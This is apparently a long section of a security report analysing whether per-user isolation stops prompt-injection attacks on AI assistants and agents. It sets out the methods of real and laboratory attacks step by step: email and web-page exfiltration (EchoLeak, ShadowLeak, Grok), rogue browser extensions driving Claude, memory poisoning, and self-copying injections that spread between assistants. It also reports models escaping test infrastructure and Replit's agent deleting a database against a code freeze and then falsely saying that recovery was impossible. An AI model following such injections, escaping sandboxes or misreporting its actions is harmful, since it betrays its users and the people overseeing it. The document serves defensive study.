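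*Sandlock* proposes dividing a task into stages with different limits, so that no stage both reads untrusted text and has network access. This resembles the designs that separate planning from reading, and it suits tasks that a developer can divide in advance.

Per-user isolation alone doesn't require such cuts. Anna's assistant loses access only to what belongs to other people, so it stays useful, but it also keeps all the access it needs to carry out Marek's instruction.

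## What an injected agent can do inside one user's account

Critics of per-user isolation say that most attacks, like Marek's theft of the salary list, would work even if the boundaries between users were perfect.

Published attacks on real products are a biased test of this claim. The products discussed here already give each customer a separate account, and the thefts this prevents don't appear in published findings. The cases can therefore show how much harm remains despite isolation, but not how much isolation prevents.

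### EchoLeak: an email to one employee

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could make Copilot leak this material by sending an employee an email. The flaw is known as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives Aim's own account, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses the case largely from that account.

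The email contained only text. Its instructions were worded as a request to the employee and never mentioned AI, so Microsoft's injection filter didn't block it. Aim also made the email relevant to many common office topics, so Copilot was likely to retrieve it when the employee asked about one of them. The attack was "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or follow a link, but they did have to ask Copilot something. Isolating users would have made no difference at this stage, because the sender had no account with the company and an inbox has to accept mail from outsiders.

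Copilot could search the employee's mailbox, cloud storage, Office files, Teams chats and the company's internal sites. The attack could leak anything in the context window when Copilot answered, including the conversation so far and any retrieved documents. This was less than everything the employee could open, but the email instructed Copilot to choose the most sensitive item. As Ravia describes it, Copilot was in effect a confused deputy.

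Isolation limited the damage here because Copilot had only the rights of the employee it was helping. It could not read files that only a colleague had access to, but it could read files shared with that employee. Isolating colleagues' assistants from one another does little to protect a folder they can all read. For example, if an attacker emails 30 employees who can all read a folder, and each email has an independent 0.2% chance of success, the folder has a 5.8% chance of leaking.

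Copilot could not send email, so the attacker had to get the data out another way. Copilot's answer included an image whose web address contained the stolen text, and the employee's browser requested the image automatically. Microsoft had two safeguards against this. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but missed some link formats. The browser loaded images only from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft service would pass the request on to an outside address. Claude Cowork's list of approved addresses had a similar weakness. User isolation does not affect this step, but stricter egress control would have stopped the theft.

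The email also told Copilot not to mention it as a source. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image.

### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported that customers did not have to do anything and that there was no evidence of malicious use. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that both ratings describe an attack that requires no account and no action by the victim.

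Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips incoming outside content of the kind of links and images used in the attack, and that new options can keep it from using external communications in certain contexts. Both changes limit what an outsider's text can influence without affecting the boundary between users, though the second also makes Copilot less useful.

Isolation was still worth having, because one credential for all customers could have exposed other companies' files too.

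### Similar thefts before and after EchoLeak

EchoLeak was less new than Reddy and Gujral suggest when they write that people had considered such attacks largely theoretical before it. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack on the same product, Copilot, that a researcher discovered in February 2024. A phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link, but the theft succeeded only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. EchoLeak's main advance was that it needed no click. Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products, all of which met the three conditions in his rule.

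ShadowLeak, another attack from 2025, worked against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email contained hidden instructions for the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that included their contents. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers and sent the request from there, so a company that monitored its employees' browsers and computers might have had no record of the theft. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

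A drawback of giving each user's agent a separate cloud machine is that the customer's own network controls don't cover that machine, so the provider has to restrict outgoing traffic.

Fixing individual flaws has not ended this kind of attack. In August 2026, SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* mentioned a new attack that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a password. Punto Informatico's *Grok svela dati personali con la generazione dei riassunti* reported that Microsoft had patched a Copilot bug, presumably the one behind this attack.

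### The Grok report

*Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), by the security company Adversa AI, claims that a web page could make Grok, xAI's chatbot, send a user's conversation to an attacker. The user only had to ask Grok to summarise the page. In the reported attack, the page contained encrypted instructions, which filters could not read because they inspect text without running code. Grok decrypted the instructions in its own sandbox and followed them. Without asking for approval, it then opened a web address that contained the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and prompts from the conversation.

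Per-user isolation would not have helped, because all the data came from the conversation the user had open. The sandbox didn't help either. It could confine the decryption program, but the decrypted text went back to the model, which had a browsing tool outside the sandbox.

Although the report's title refers to leaked "chat histories", Adversa's researchers tried the attack only on the current conversation and did not examine whether it could reach other chats or Grok's memory, according to Xakep's *Исследователи обошли защиту Grok и Gemini, отправляя ИИ зашифрованные промпты* (2026). About 40% of their 20 attempts succeeded, but with so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. Most failures occurred because Grok made a mistake in the decryption, so they are not evidence that its defences worked.

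No independent test seems to have confirmed the claim. SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026) and the other press reports repeat Adversa's findings. According to РБК-Україна's *Grok може злити хакерам ваші чати* (2026), xAI acknowledged the report in June but gave no date for a fix, and SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, declined to comment. Adversa could still reproduce the attack on 19 August. It withheld the attack's exact text, which protects users but makes its results harder to check. It also sells a product that it says stops such attacks on coding agents.

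The claim is still plausible because it closely resembles attacks that Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed by fixing them. Rony Utevsky, the Adversa researcher behind it, said the theft did not work on Google's Gemini because Gemini's tool for running code can't reach outside websites, according to The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions*. That supports the case for egress control, but Adversa's own post describes the data leaving through Grok's browsing tool, so the code tool may not be the whole explanation.

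Adversa's advice to developers includes reading untrusted pages with a model that has no tools or credentials, and asking the user before an agent contacts a new address. The request should show all the data the agent is about to send. None of the recommendations is about separating users from one another.

### Browser agents that take orders from other software

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. One of the attacks was on Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Claude read pages and press buttons on sites where the user is logged in.

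In April, before the July attack, the security company LayerX reported a flaw called ClaudeBleed. Claude for Chrome accepted commands from any program running on Anthropic's website, including other extensions the user had installed. In demonstrations, such an extension made Claude send emails, share Google Drive files with outsiders and copy private code. It could also make Claude summarise the inbox and then delete the traces, according to LatestLY's *Anthropic Claude in Chrome Extension Vulnerable to Hijacking*.

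Anthropic responded in May by limiting outside programs to nine built-in tasks. Manifold Security, another security company, then found that an extension could still start these tasks by faking a click. Three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, calendar or latest Google document. Claude asks for approval by default, but users can turn this off with the "Act without asking" setting. Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 when approval is required and 9.6 when it isn't.

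This claim has better support than the one about Grok. The Hacker News' *Researchers Say Claude for Chrome Flaw Lets Rogue Extensions Trigger Gmail Reads* (2026) reports that the news site unpacked the current version of Claude for Chrome and found the faulty code itself. Anthropic had closed Manifold's report because it was already tracking the underlying problem, and there was no patch as of 14 July.

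The attack is more accurately called a confused deputy attack than indirect prompt injection (Manifold's label), because the attacker no longer writes any of the text the model reads. The nine-task limit also greatly reduced the possible damage. Starting a task that reads the inbox doesn't by itself deliver the mail to the attacker, whereas an attacker free to write any command could have told Claude to send it.

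A separate virtual machine for each user would not have stopped either attack if the user had installed the malicious extension in the same browser as Claude, because the boundary that failed was between two programs belonging to the same person.

### When one account covers two computers

An account can include more than one machine. Claude Dispatch let people send tasks from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, a program that can run commands on their computer. In November 2026, Weizman reported in *ThisBash Escape* that a malicious browser extension could use Dispatch to run code on any computer signed in to the same Claude account. The extension could also approve Claude's permission prompts, according to *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (The Hacker News, 2026).

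Suppose Anna signs in to her personal Claude account on her work laptop. An extension in her browser at home could then run code on the laptop and reach her company's files. Both computers are on the same account, so per-user isolation permits the connection. Her company would need to separate her work from her private life, which it could do by allowing only company accounts on its laptops.

Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman argues that other Claude features have the same design. His employer sells security products for browser extensions and AI agents, so it has an interest in presenting the problem as general.

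### Attacks that outlast the conversation

Another attack published in July 2026 involved poisoned memory, meaning stored notes that an attacker has altered to influence an agent's later work. Greshake and colleagues showed something similar with their mock assistant in 2023.

Researchers have also demonstrated lasting control over a commercial product. A talk summary on the security blog mbgsec describes an attack on people who had connected ChatGPT to Google Drive. An attacker who knew only the victim's email address could take control of the current conversation and all future ones, and use ChatGPT to access the victim's files. The attacker could also turn ChatGPT against the victim, for instance by having it steer them towards malware or a bad business decision. The summary lists the flaw as fixed.

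An injection can affect future conversations only if it leaves something stored in the user's account, and isolation between users doesn't remove what is stored there. If Marek's email makes Anna's assistant save a note that his invoices never need checking, the note could affect every later invoice, even after she deletes the email. Starting each task with an empty memory would prevent this, but the assistant would also forget her real preferences. A less drastic remedy is to record the source of each note and let Anna review any that came from outside text.

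### Harm that never leaves the account

Some injections work without sending any data out. In 2024, Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* showed that text planted in a PDF could control Grok's summary of the document. xAI had also begun to put the user's name and region in the context, so an attacker could write instructions that took effect only for a particular person or country. This makes the manipulation harder to notice, because a colleague who asks for the same summary may get one that wasn't manipulated.

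Rankings are open to the same kind of attack. Suppose Anna asks her assistant to compare quotes from three suppliers, and Marek's quote contains a hidden instruction for any assistant to rank it first. The assistant only reads the documents Anna gave it and writes a recommendation, so there is no harmful tool call to block, as with the promoted hotel in ROPE's tests. Anna may pay too much, but her account will contain no evidence of a theft.

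An injected agent can also do damage without leaking data, by changing or deleting it. The nine tasks in Claude for Chrome could create calendar meetings and change sales leads in Salesforce, a customer database, according to Phonandroid's *L'assistant IA d'Anthropic dans Chrome ouvre une porte dérobée vers votre Gmail*. The talk *Current State of AI Agent Security* gives the example of an injected coding agent that might erase a user's home directory. It also mentions fraud and data tampering among the attacks that succeeded in red-teaming.

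An injected agent can send money out of the user's account. A filter that looks for private data would miss these payments because they move money rather than secrets. SecurityWeek has reported on injections that trick agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Spending limits and a list of approved payees would help.

These other harms have occurred repeatedly in testing. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* describes a 2025 competition in which participants attacked 22 models across 44 scenarios. Confidentiality breaches were one of four categories, alongside prohibited actions, prohibited information and conflicting objectives. Every model failed at least once in every category, and 12.7% of attacks succeeded on average. The models are now old, but the results suggest blocking data theft would leave much of the problem unsolved.

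### Demonstrations and attacks in use

Researchers carried out all the attacks named above, and there is no public evidence that criminals used any of them. Microsoft told Aim that EchoLeak had affected no customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis* found no sign of a public campaign using ShadowLeak, and Cyber Security News (2026) wrote that there were no known reports of abuse of the Grok flaw.

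Microsoft runs Copilot and can examine its own records, so its assurance is stronger evidence than an absence of reports. Victims may not notice an attack that leaves only a broken image, or one whose traffic never passes through their own computers. On the other hand, most of the companies that publish such attacks sell protection against them. Their demonstrations show that an attack is possible, but not how often anyone would attempt it.

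Attackers plant injections outside the laboratory. Google searched web content for them in April 2026 and, in SecurityWeek's summary, found malicious injections "increasing, but sophistication still low". In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for indirect injection against AI agents. Such tools are evidence of intent and could let less skilled attackers use methods that previously required a research team.

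Malicious browser extensions are common enough to make the attacks on Claude for Chrome realistic. Phonandroid mentions 108 fraudulent extensions in Google's store that collected passwords and login tokens. Playtech's *Breșă în Claude pentru Chrome* reports that Google has announced it will ban extensions that manipulate AI assistants. The ban can only stop extensions that Google detects.

For now, the average user is probably at low risk from any single injection, since current models resist most simple attacks. The demonstrations are better evidence of how much a skilled attacker could take from a chosen victim than of the average user's risk. How much the attacker could take depends little on access to anyone else's account.

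### The cases compared

Per-user isolation would not have stopped any of these attacks. The attacks marked "No" in the table used only what the victim's account already allowed.

| Case | Data exposed or harm done | Authority used | Did user isolation help? | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Mail, files and chats in Copilot's context | One employee's reading rights | Partly: it protected files the employee could not open | Keeping outside mail apart from internal files; stricter egress control |
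| ShadowLeak | Sensitive Gmail messages | The user's Gmail connection and the agent's web access | No | Egress control on OpenAI's servers |
| Grok report (unconfirmed) | Name, location, subscription level and prompts from the current conversation | Grok's browsing tool | No | Approval for new addresses; reading web pages without tools |
| ClaudeBleed | Mail, Drive files and private code; emails sent and traces deleted | The user's logged-in browser | No | Checking which program sent the command |
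| Fake click in Claude for Chrome | Mail, calendar and latest document read; records changed | The same browser, limited to nine tasks | No | Checking that a person clicked; keeping approval on |
| Claude Dispatch | Code run on another of the user's computers | Claude Desktop's right to run commands | No: both computers shared an account | Separate work and private accounts; approval on the computer itself |
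| ChatGPT with Google Drive | Drive files; control of later conversations | The user's Drive connection | No | Separating sessions; reviewing stored notes |
| Altered PDF summary | A false answer | None beyond answering the user | No | Comparing the summary with the document |

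## Whether the boundaries between users hold

The attacks on Copilot, Claude and the other products stayed within one person's account, so they did not test the boundaries between accounts. Those boundaries hold only if users share nothing that could carry data or authority between them. Many services deliberately allow such sharing, because colleagues want to exchange documents and learn from each other's work. A fault in the service's own software or in the sandbox can also expose one user to another.

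### Memory that every user can write to

An agent with long-term memory saves records of past tasks. For each new request, it retrieves the most similar records and uses them as examples. *SMSR* (2026), a paper on protecting such memories, contrasts them with fixed collections of company documents. The agent adds to its memory after almost every interaction, so an attacker can tamper with the memory through the same process that makes it useful. If several people share the memory, any of them can influence the answers the others get.

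Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, tested how much an ordinary user could achieve this way. Their attack, called MINJA, requires no access to the memory itself. Suppose a hospital's agent answers questions about patients, and an attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's records:

1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about patient A and adds a claim that A's data is now stored under B.
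2. The agent accepts the claim, looks up B and saves the exchange in the shared memory.
3. The attacker asks more questions with shorter and shorter versions of the claim. The agent copies the reasoning in its saved examples, until it looks up B even when the question mentions only A.
4. A doctor asks about patient A. The agent retrieves the attacker's exchanges because they resemble the doctor's question, and answers from B's records.

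Dong and colleagues tried this on three agents running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which handled hospital records, online shopping and general-knowledge questions. For each target, the attacker sent 10 or 15 queries, mixed with 30 or 50 harmless ones from other users. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's queries planted a malicious record, and 76.8% of later questions about the target produced the reasoning the attacker wanted. That second rate ranged from 57.0% for attacks that swapped one patient for another to 98.9% for the shopping agent running on GPT-4o.

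Filters did not catch the attack reliably. With instructions written for this attack, GPT-4o flagged 131 of 135 attack queries on one set of hospital records, but none of the 135 in the shopping test. With general instructions to flag anything risky, it flagged 53 of the shopping queries, but also 34 of 50 harmless hospital queries.

The attack can be much weaker when the memory already contains good examples. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the hospital attack on GPT-4o mini. It succeeded 62% of the time with an empty memory, but only 6.67% when the memory started with six genuine records, two of them about the same patient. They tested only one pair of patients. When Dong and colleagues increased the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100, success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% for swapped patients but stayed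 above 80% for swapped medicines and for shopping. The harmless queries in Dong and colleagues' tests did not mention the target, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies. A newly admitted patient, with few genuine records, would probably have the least protection.

Dong and colleagues recommend giving each user a separate memory, which closes this route but stops users from benefiting from each other's experience. Sunil and colleagues describe the hospital memory as shared because one staff member's queries are useful to the rest. According to *MemPoison* (2026), workplace assistants in chat services such as Slack also summarise group conversations into a shared memory, where a message from any member can affect later answers to everyone.

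*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) proposes a system that shares reusable experiences between users while keeping each person's preferences separate, and calls for consent and safeguards in real use. This separation mainly protects privacy. A false record that patient A's data has moved looks like a reusable experience, so the system would probably share it with other users.

### An outsider's email in a private memory

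Text from outside can still enter a private memory. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) built a simulated email assistant in *Trojan Hippo Bench* whose memory belonged to one trusted user. The attacker could only send that user an email. When the user asked the assistant to read the mail, it saved the attacker's hidden instruction in its memory. The instruction had no effect until the user discussed a sensitive subject, such as tax or health. The assistant then emailed the user's message to the attacker.

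Das and colleagues used an automated search to refine the emails. Without defences, the attack succeeded up to 85% of the time against GPT-5 mini and up to 100% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, even after 100 harmless sessions. Four defences reduced the success rate to between 0% and 5% in most set-ups, but some prevented the assistant from doing useful work.

Jing and colleagues cite this research as evidence that shared memory is dangerous, but it supports a different conclusion because the memory was private and the test excluded malicious users. Separate memories stop one user from writing directly into another's, but an outsider can still reach each memory by email. An assistant that has stored the outsider's text may then pass it on when it next writes to someone.

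### Why an email passes through every wall

Suppose Marek's hidden line tells Anna's assistant to include the same line in every email it writes. Anna then asks it to write to Ben, whose own assistant runs on a separate machine with separate files, memory and credentials. The email meets each layer of isolation in turn:

- Anna's credential allows her assistant to send mail in her name.
- Egress control allows her assistant to contact the mail server.
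- Ben's credential allows his assistant to read his inbox.
- Ben's sandbox restricts programs, but the email is only text, which goes into his assistant's context window.

Marek's instruction moved from Anna's account to Ben's, although neither assistant opened anything that belonged to the other's user. Anna's rights, R(Anna), include sending mail to Ben, and R(Ben) includes reading it, so both assistants stayed within the limit that isolation guarantees.

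Checking the sender doesn't help much, because the email came from Anna's account. Ben's assistant may even treat it as more trustworthy than a message from Marek. Labels like those in FIDES could mark the text as untrusted inside Anna's assistant, but an ordinary email wouldn't carry the label to Ben's. The same is true of a shared document or calendar invitation. Isolation controls who may use a channel, so it doesn't catch dangerous text sent through a permitted one.

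### Text that copies itself

An injection that makes each assistant pass it on can spread like a computer worm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes the best-known early test, the Morris II study. The injected text combined a jailbreak to give it priority, an instruction to repeat the whole text in the output, and a harmful task. The email assistants automatically stored incoming messages and retrieved relevant ones when they drafted new mail. A poisoned message could therefore reappear in a later draft, along with sensitive details from the victim's context.

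In a laboratory test, researchers used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. The test depended on assistants that automatically stored and retrieved every incoming message.

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) studied the same effect among agents that work together inside one application. The first agent read an email, PDF or web page, and the others summarised and edited its output in turn. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 360 combinations of user request and attack for the simpler harms, such as scams. When each agent saw only part of the earlier messages, an injection that did not copy itself rarely got past the second agent. Self-copying injections continued down the chain, though they succeeded about 20% less often than when every agent saw the full history.

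They also simulated a town in which agents with separate memories talked in random pairs. Starting from one compromised agent, the injection reached all 50 agents after about 11 rounds, but only when it manipulated the model that rated each memory's importance into giving it the top score. Otherwise, it died out after three rounds.

Defences worked better in combination. Labelling each message with the name of the agent that wrote it reduced attack success by only 5%, and marking agents' text with a special symbol still let 76% of attacks through. Using both stopped every attack, but Lee and Tiwari had written the attacks by hand. Nasr and colleagues have shown that stopping such attacks proves little about how a defence would hold up against an attacker who adapts.

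Separate contexts block some of this spread. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) tested a setup in which a single model call chose the actions of two robots. An injection that only one robot encountered affected the other in three of five trials. Using a separate call for each robot stopped the injection from spreading through the shared prompt, but did not protect either robot from injections in its own surroundings. Per-user isolation should have the same effect, as long as the users' assistants never read each other's work.

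### Isolated assistants that exchange files

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tests isolation most directly because its assistants had private memories, private files and no way to contact one another. The researchers simulated 36 workplaces and social groups of 3 to 12 people, each with an assistant running in OpenClaw. Over 10 to 20 time steps, the people asked their assistants to read, write and edit files, and exchanged those files as colleagues would. At the start, one file contained an injection.

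For the injection to keep spreading, an assistant that read the file had to save the attacker's goal in its memory and later include it in an unrelated document, which then had to affect the next reader's assistant. Assistants tend to shorten and reword what they remember, so the injection degrades with each copy. In the main version of the attack, infected assistants therefore sent each new document to the attacker's server, which inserted a fresh copy of the injection.

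In the table of results, a chain of four means that the injection reached one assistant from the original file and then passed through three more, one after another.

| Model | Assistants that stored the attacker's goal | Runs in which at least one did | Runs with a chain of four or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 80% | 24% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 47% | 78% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 99% | 61% |
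| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98% | 100% | 76% |

Many chains stopped only because the simulation ended. To correct for this, the researchers estimated the probability p that a chain continues from one assistant to the next. If S(1) is the chance that the original file infects anyone, the chance of a chain at least h assistants long is

S(h) = S(1) × p^(h − 1)

The choice of model makes a large difference even when the isolation is identical. For GPT-5.6 Luna, p was 0.71, so a chain of seven has about a 10% chance. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, p was 0.98, so the chance is nearly 90%.

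Three larger simulations, with 30 people each, started with three poisoned files. The injection reached 60% to 80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and at least 90% of those running GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek V4 Pro. One document kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps. Clearing an assistant's memory would not end such an outbreak, because the assistant could pick up the injection again from the next infected file.

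Across all the simulations, 96% to 100% of infected assistants also sent documents to the attacker's server, including assistants whose users the attacker had never contacted.

Several conditions favoured the attacker. The main version needs assistants that can upload documents to an unfamiliar address, so strict egress control would stop it and leave only the version that deteriorates. Everyone in a simulation used the same model, and the researchers had optimised the injection for that model. Optimising it for GPT-5.6 Luna took 4,002 trial jobs. The researchers stopped a similar search against Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost, when the injection was reaching a second assistant about 20% of the time. The people in the simulation also never noticed strange passages in documents, whereas a real colleague might.

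By default, OpenClaw doesn't check what the assistant saves and has no list of approved public sites. A ready-made classifier that looked for instructions from someone other than the user flagged every memory infected by the main attack, along with 4 of 24 harmless memories that resembled instructions. Checking the most widely shared documents first could also help, because in the larger simulations a fifth of the infected assistants caused 69% of the transmissions.

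There is little evidence of such spread outside the laboratory. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites an OpenAI report that self-copying injections emerged while the company was training its models against attacks, with no effects beyond simulated tool calls. The paper also cites a count of 506 posts containing injections within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Those posts show that people plant injections where agents will read them, but not that the injections spread from one agent to another.

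### Faults that show one customer another's data

Some leaks between customers involve no attacker and no error by a language model. In March 2023, ChatGPT showed some users other people's details. A fault in the open-source library redis-py had led to a caching error, according to ForkLog's *ChatGPT outage exposed subscribers’ payment information* (2023). A cache stores recently used data for quick access. If the software matches a stored record with the wrong request, one customer receives another's data, however well the service separates their accounts.

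OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* reports that a bug may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. The details included names, email and payment addresses, and the last four digits and expiry date of credit cards, but not full card numbers. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline. It believed that very few people's details had reached someone else, because this required a subscriber to take a specific step, such as opening a confirmation email sent during certain hours.

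Connectors between AI assistants and business software are another place where such mistakes can happen. In 2025, a bug in the connector from Asana, a project-management software company, leaked some customers' data to others.

Search over stored memories can fail in a similar way. If a service keeps all its users' memories in one index and retrieves whatever best matches a request, Anna's question may bring up Ben's notes. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemLeak, a study that traced leaks between simulated users to this design. The study found that any one of three repairs could block the leak: dividing the index by user, searching only the asker's records, or checking ownership before the results reach the model. The ownership check would also catch a mismatched record from a cache. All three repairs are ordinary code, so the wording of a request can't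 bypass them.

### Leaks through response times

A shared cache can also leak information through response times, even if it never returns the wrong data. Language model services often save the calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same text, which makes the second response start sooner. If customers share this cache, an attacker can guess how someone else's prompt begins, send that text, and measure the delay. A fast response suggests that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

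Timing a shared cache reveals much less than a mismatched record does. The attacker has to guess the text from its first word, and network delays make the measurement unreliable. The risk is greatest for predictable text, such as a standard form with one unknown field, where an attacker can try each likely value. A separate cache for each customer removes the leak between customers. The provider then repeats some calculations, but each customer's repeated prompts still benefit from the cache.

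### When the sandbox fails

A sandbox can fail because it is misconfigured and gives an agent access to a folder or network route that the agent should not have. The sandbox's software can be working correctly when this happens, and the agent may not need to do anything unusual to get out. An escape, by contrast, exploits a flaw in the software itself.

How much a sandbox escape affects other users depends on what is outside the sandbox. If 50 customers' containers share one machine, a flaw in the machine's kernel could expose all 50. If each customer has their own virtual machine, the attacker would also need a flaw in the software that separates the virtual machines. An escape gives access to much less if the machine outside the sandbox holds no other customer's data or credentials.

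In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure during cybersecurity tests, gained internet access and reached other organisations' systems. The models were running with reduced safeguards, so the incident is weak evidence of how often an ordinary office assistant would do the same. But it shows that providers can't assume a sandbox is secure just because it was designed to be, especially as models become better at finding flaws.

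### What a provider can repair

Mismatched records, undivided indexes and shared timing caches are ordinary engineering faults. Repairing them slows the system or takes more computing power, but it removes nothing users want, because they don't need each other's private data. Sandbox flaws are also engineering faults, but they need continual attention because repairing one does not prevent others. A provider can test for all these faults directly, for example by creating two accounts and checking whether either can retrieve a marked record belonging to the other.

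These faults matter more than their simplicity suggests. The ChatGPT leak affected real customers, whereas the self-spreading injections have appeared only in experiments. A single fault in a central service can also expose many people at once, including people who never exchange files.

Shared memory is a harder case. A provider can divide it by user, but colleagues then lose the pooled experience they wanted. A compromise is to share only records that a responsible person has approved, but that person has to spend time reviewing them and could still be fooled by a short, plausible claim that a patient's data has moved.

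Email and shared documents can't be fixed in a comparable way, because people use them to let one person's text influence another's work. *MemPoison* acknowledges that attackers can reach even strictly separated memories through web pages, shared documents and incoming mail. A provider can slow the spread by checking what assistants save, restricting where they send documents and using a more resistant model, but it can't remove the route without preventing Anna's assistant from writing to Ben.

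How much this matters depends on whether customers exchange messages or share files. Once the provider had repaired its faults, five hundred small firms that never correspond with each other would pose little risk to one another. In Anna's firm, everyone edits the same files, so separate assistants would still read whatever the others had written.

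## What isolation does about false output

An assistant can give its own user a false answer even when customers are completely isolated from one another. If the user believes the answer, isolation can't prevent the resulting harm, because the answer came through the channel that the service exists to provide. But if an agent acts on false information about the system it works in, limits on its access can still reduce the damage.

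### The refund Air Canada's chatbot promised

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. According to the chatbot, a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price, applied for the reduction within a week, and spent the next few months trying to get the money back.

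In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission" and held the company responsible for everything on its website. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy on another page, which the chatbot's answer linked to. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

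The case is weak evidence about language models. Air Canada never disclosed how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the cause may have been an outdated script. But a hallucination would have done the same harm in the same way. No private data leaked and no other customer's account was involved, so a separate machine for Moffatt would have given the same wrong answer.

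False answers can also harm people who never used the service. On 28 May 2026, the Regional Court of Munich issued a temporary injunction against Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries it shows with search results. According to Financial Express' *Google held liable for AI Mode's incorrect*, the summaries had wrongly linked two publishers to scams and subscription traps, and none of the cited pages made those claims. The court rejected Google's argument that users could check the links.

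MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reports that Google is contesting the decision. Forrester's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (2026) reports that two German courts now treat such answers as the platform's own speech. Isolation can do even less for the publishers than it could for Moffatt, because searchers in completely separate sessions could all still read the same false claim about those publishers.

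### A confidential tool and invented references

Isolation can work as intended and still leave errors in a model's output. In December 2024, an Australian government department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Deloitte's final report, dated July 2025, cited two books that their supposed author, Lisa Burton Crawford, confirmed she had never written. It also cited a journal article that apparently did not exist and gave a real article a false title, according to letters and emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released. Fortune (2025) adds that the report contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment.

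The errors became public because Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, alerted the press. When the *Australian Financial Review* asked about the references in August, Deloitte investigated and traced the errors to generative AI. In a letter published by the Department of Finance (2025), Deloitte explained that near the end of the project, staff had used ChatGPT and the firm's own MyAssist to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the references. They had included the full list of sources in the prompt.

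MyAssist ran in a private cloud so that outsiders could not read its prompts or answers. The letter does not say which tool made which errors, but it gives no sign that confidential material leaked. Keeping that material secret could not prevent a tool from citing books that did not exist.

Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others, although checking a library catalogue would have exposed the invented books. In its apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The department demanded the return of the final instalment, A$97,587.11, and CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded over A$97,000 of a contract originally worth about A$440,000. Deloitte stood by its findings and recommendations, although the department's deputy secretary had warned that the false references could undermine their credibility.

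### The database Replit's agent deleted

A person who reads a false reference has time to look it up, but an agent can act on a false assumption within seconds. In July 2025, the investor and conference organiser Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, a service whose coding agent writes software from plain-language requests. His company, SaaStr, describes what happened:

1. Lemkin declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing. He repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters.
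2. The agent ran some database queries that returned nothing. It then ran commands that deleted the live database, with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.
3. The agent reported that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, was impossible.
4. Lemkin tried to recover the data anyway and succeeded.

It is hard to establish whether a hallucination caused the deletion. SaaStr's explanation that the agent reacted to the empty results is an interpretation. But the report about the rollback was false, and it could have done more lasting damage, because Lemkin would have given up on data that still existed if he had believed it.

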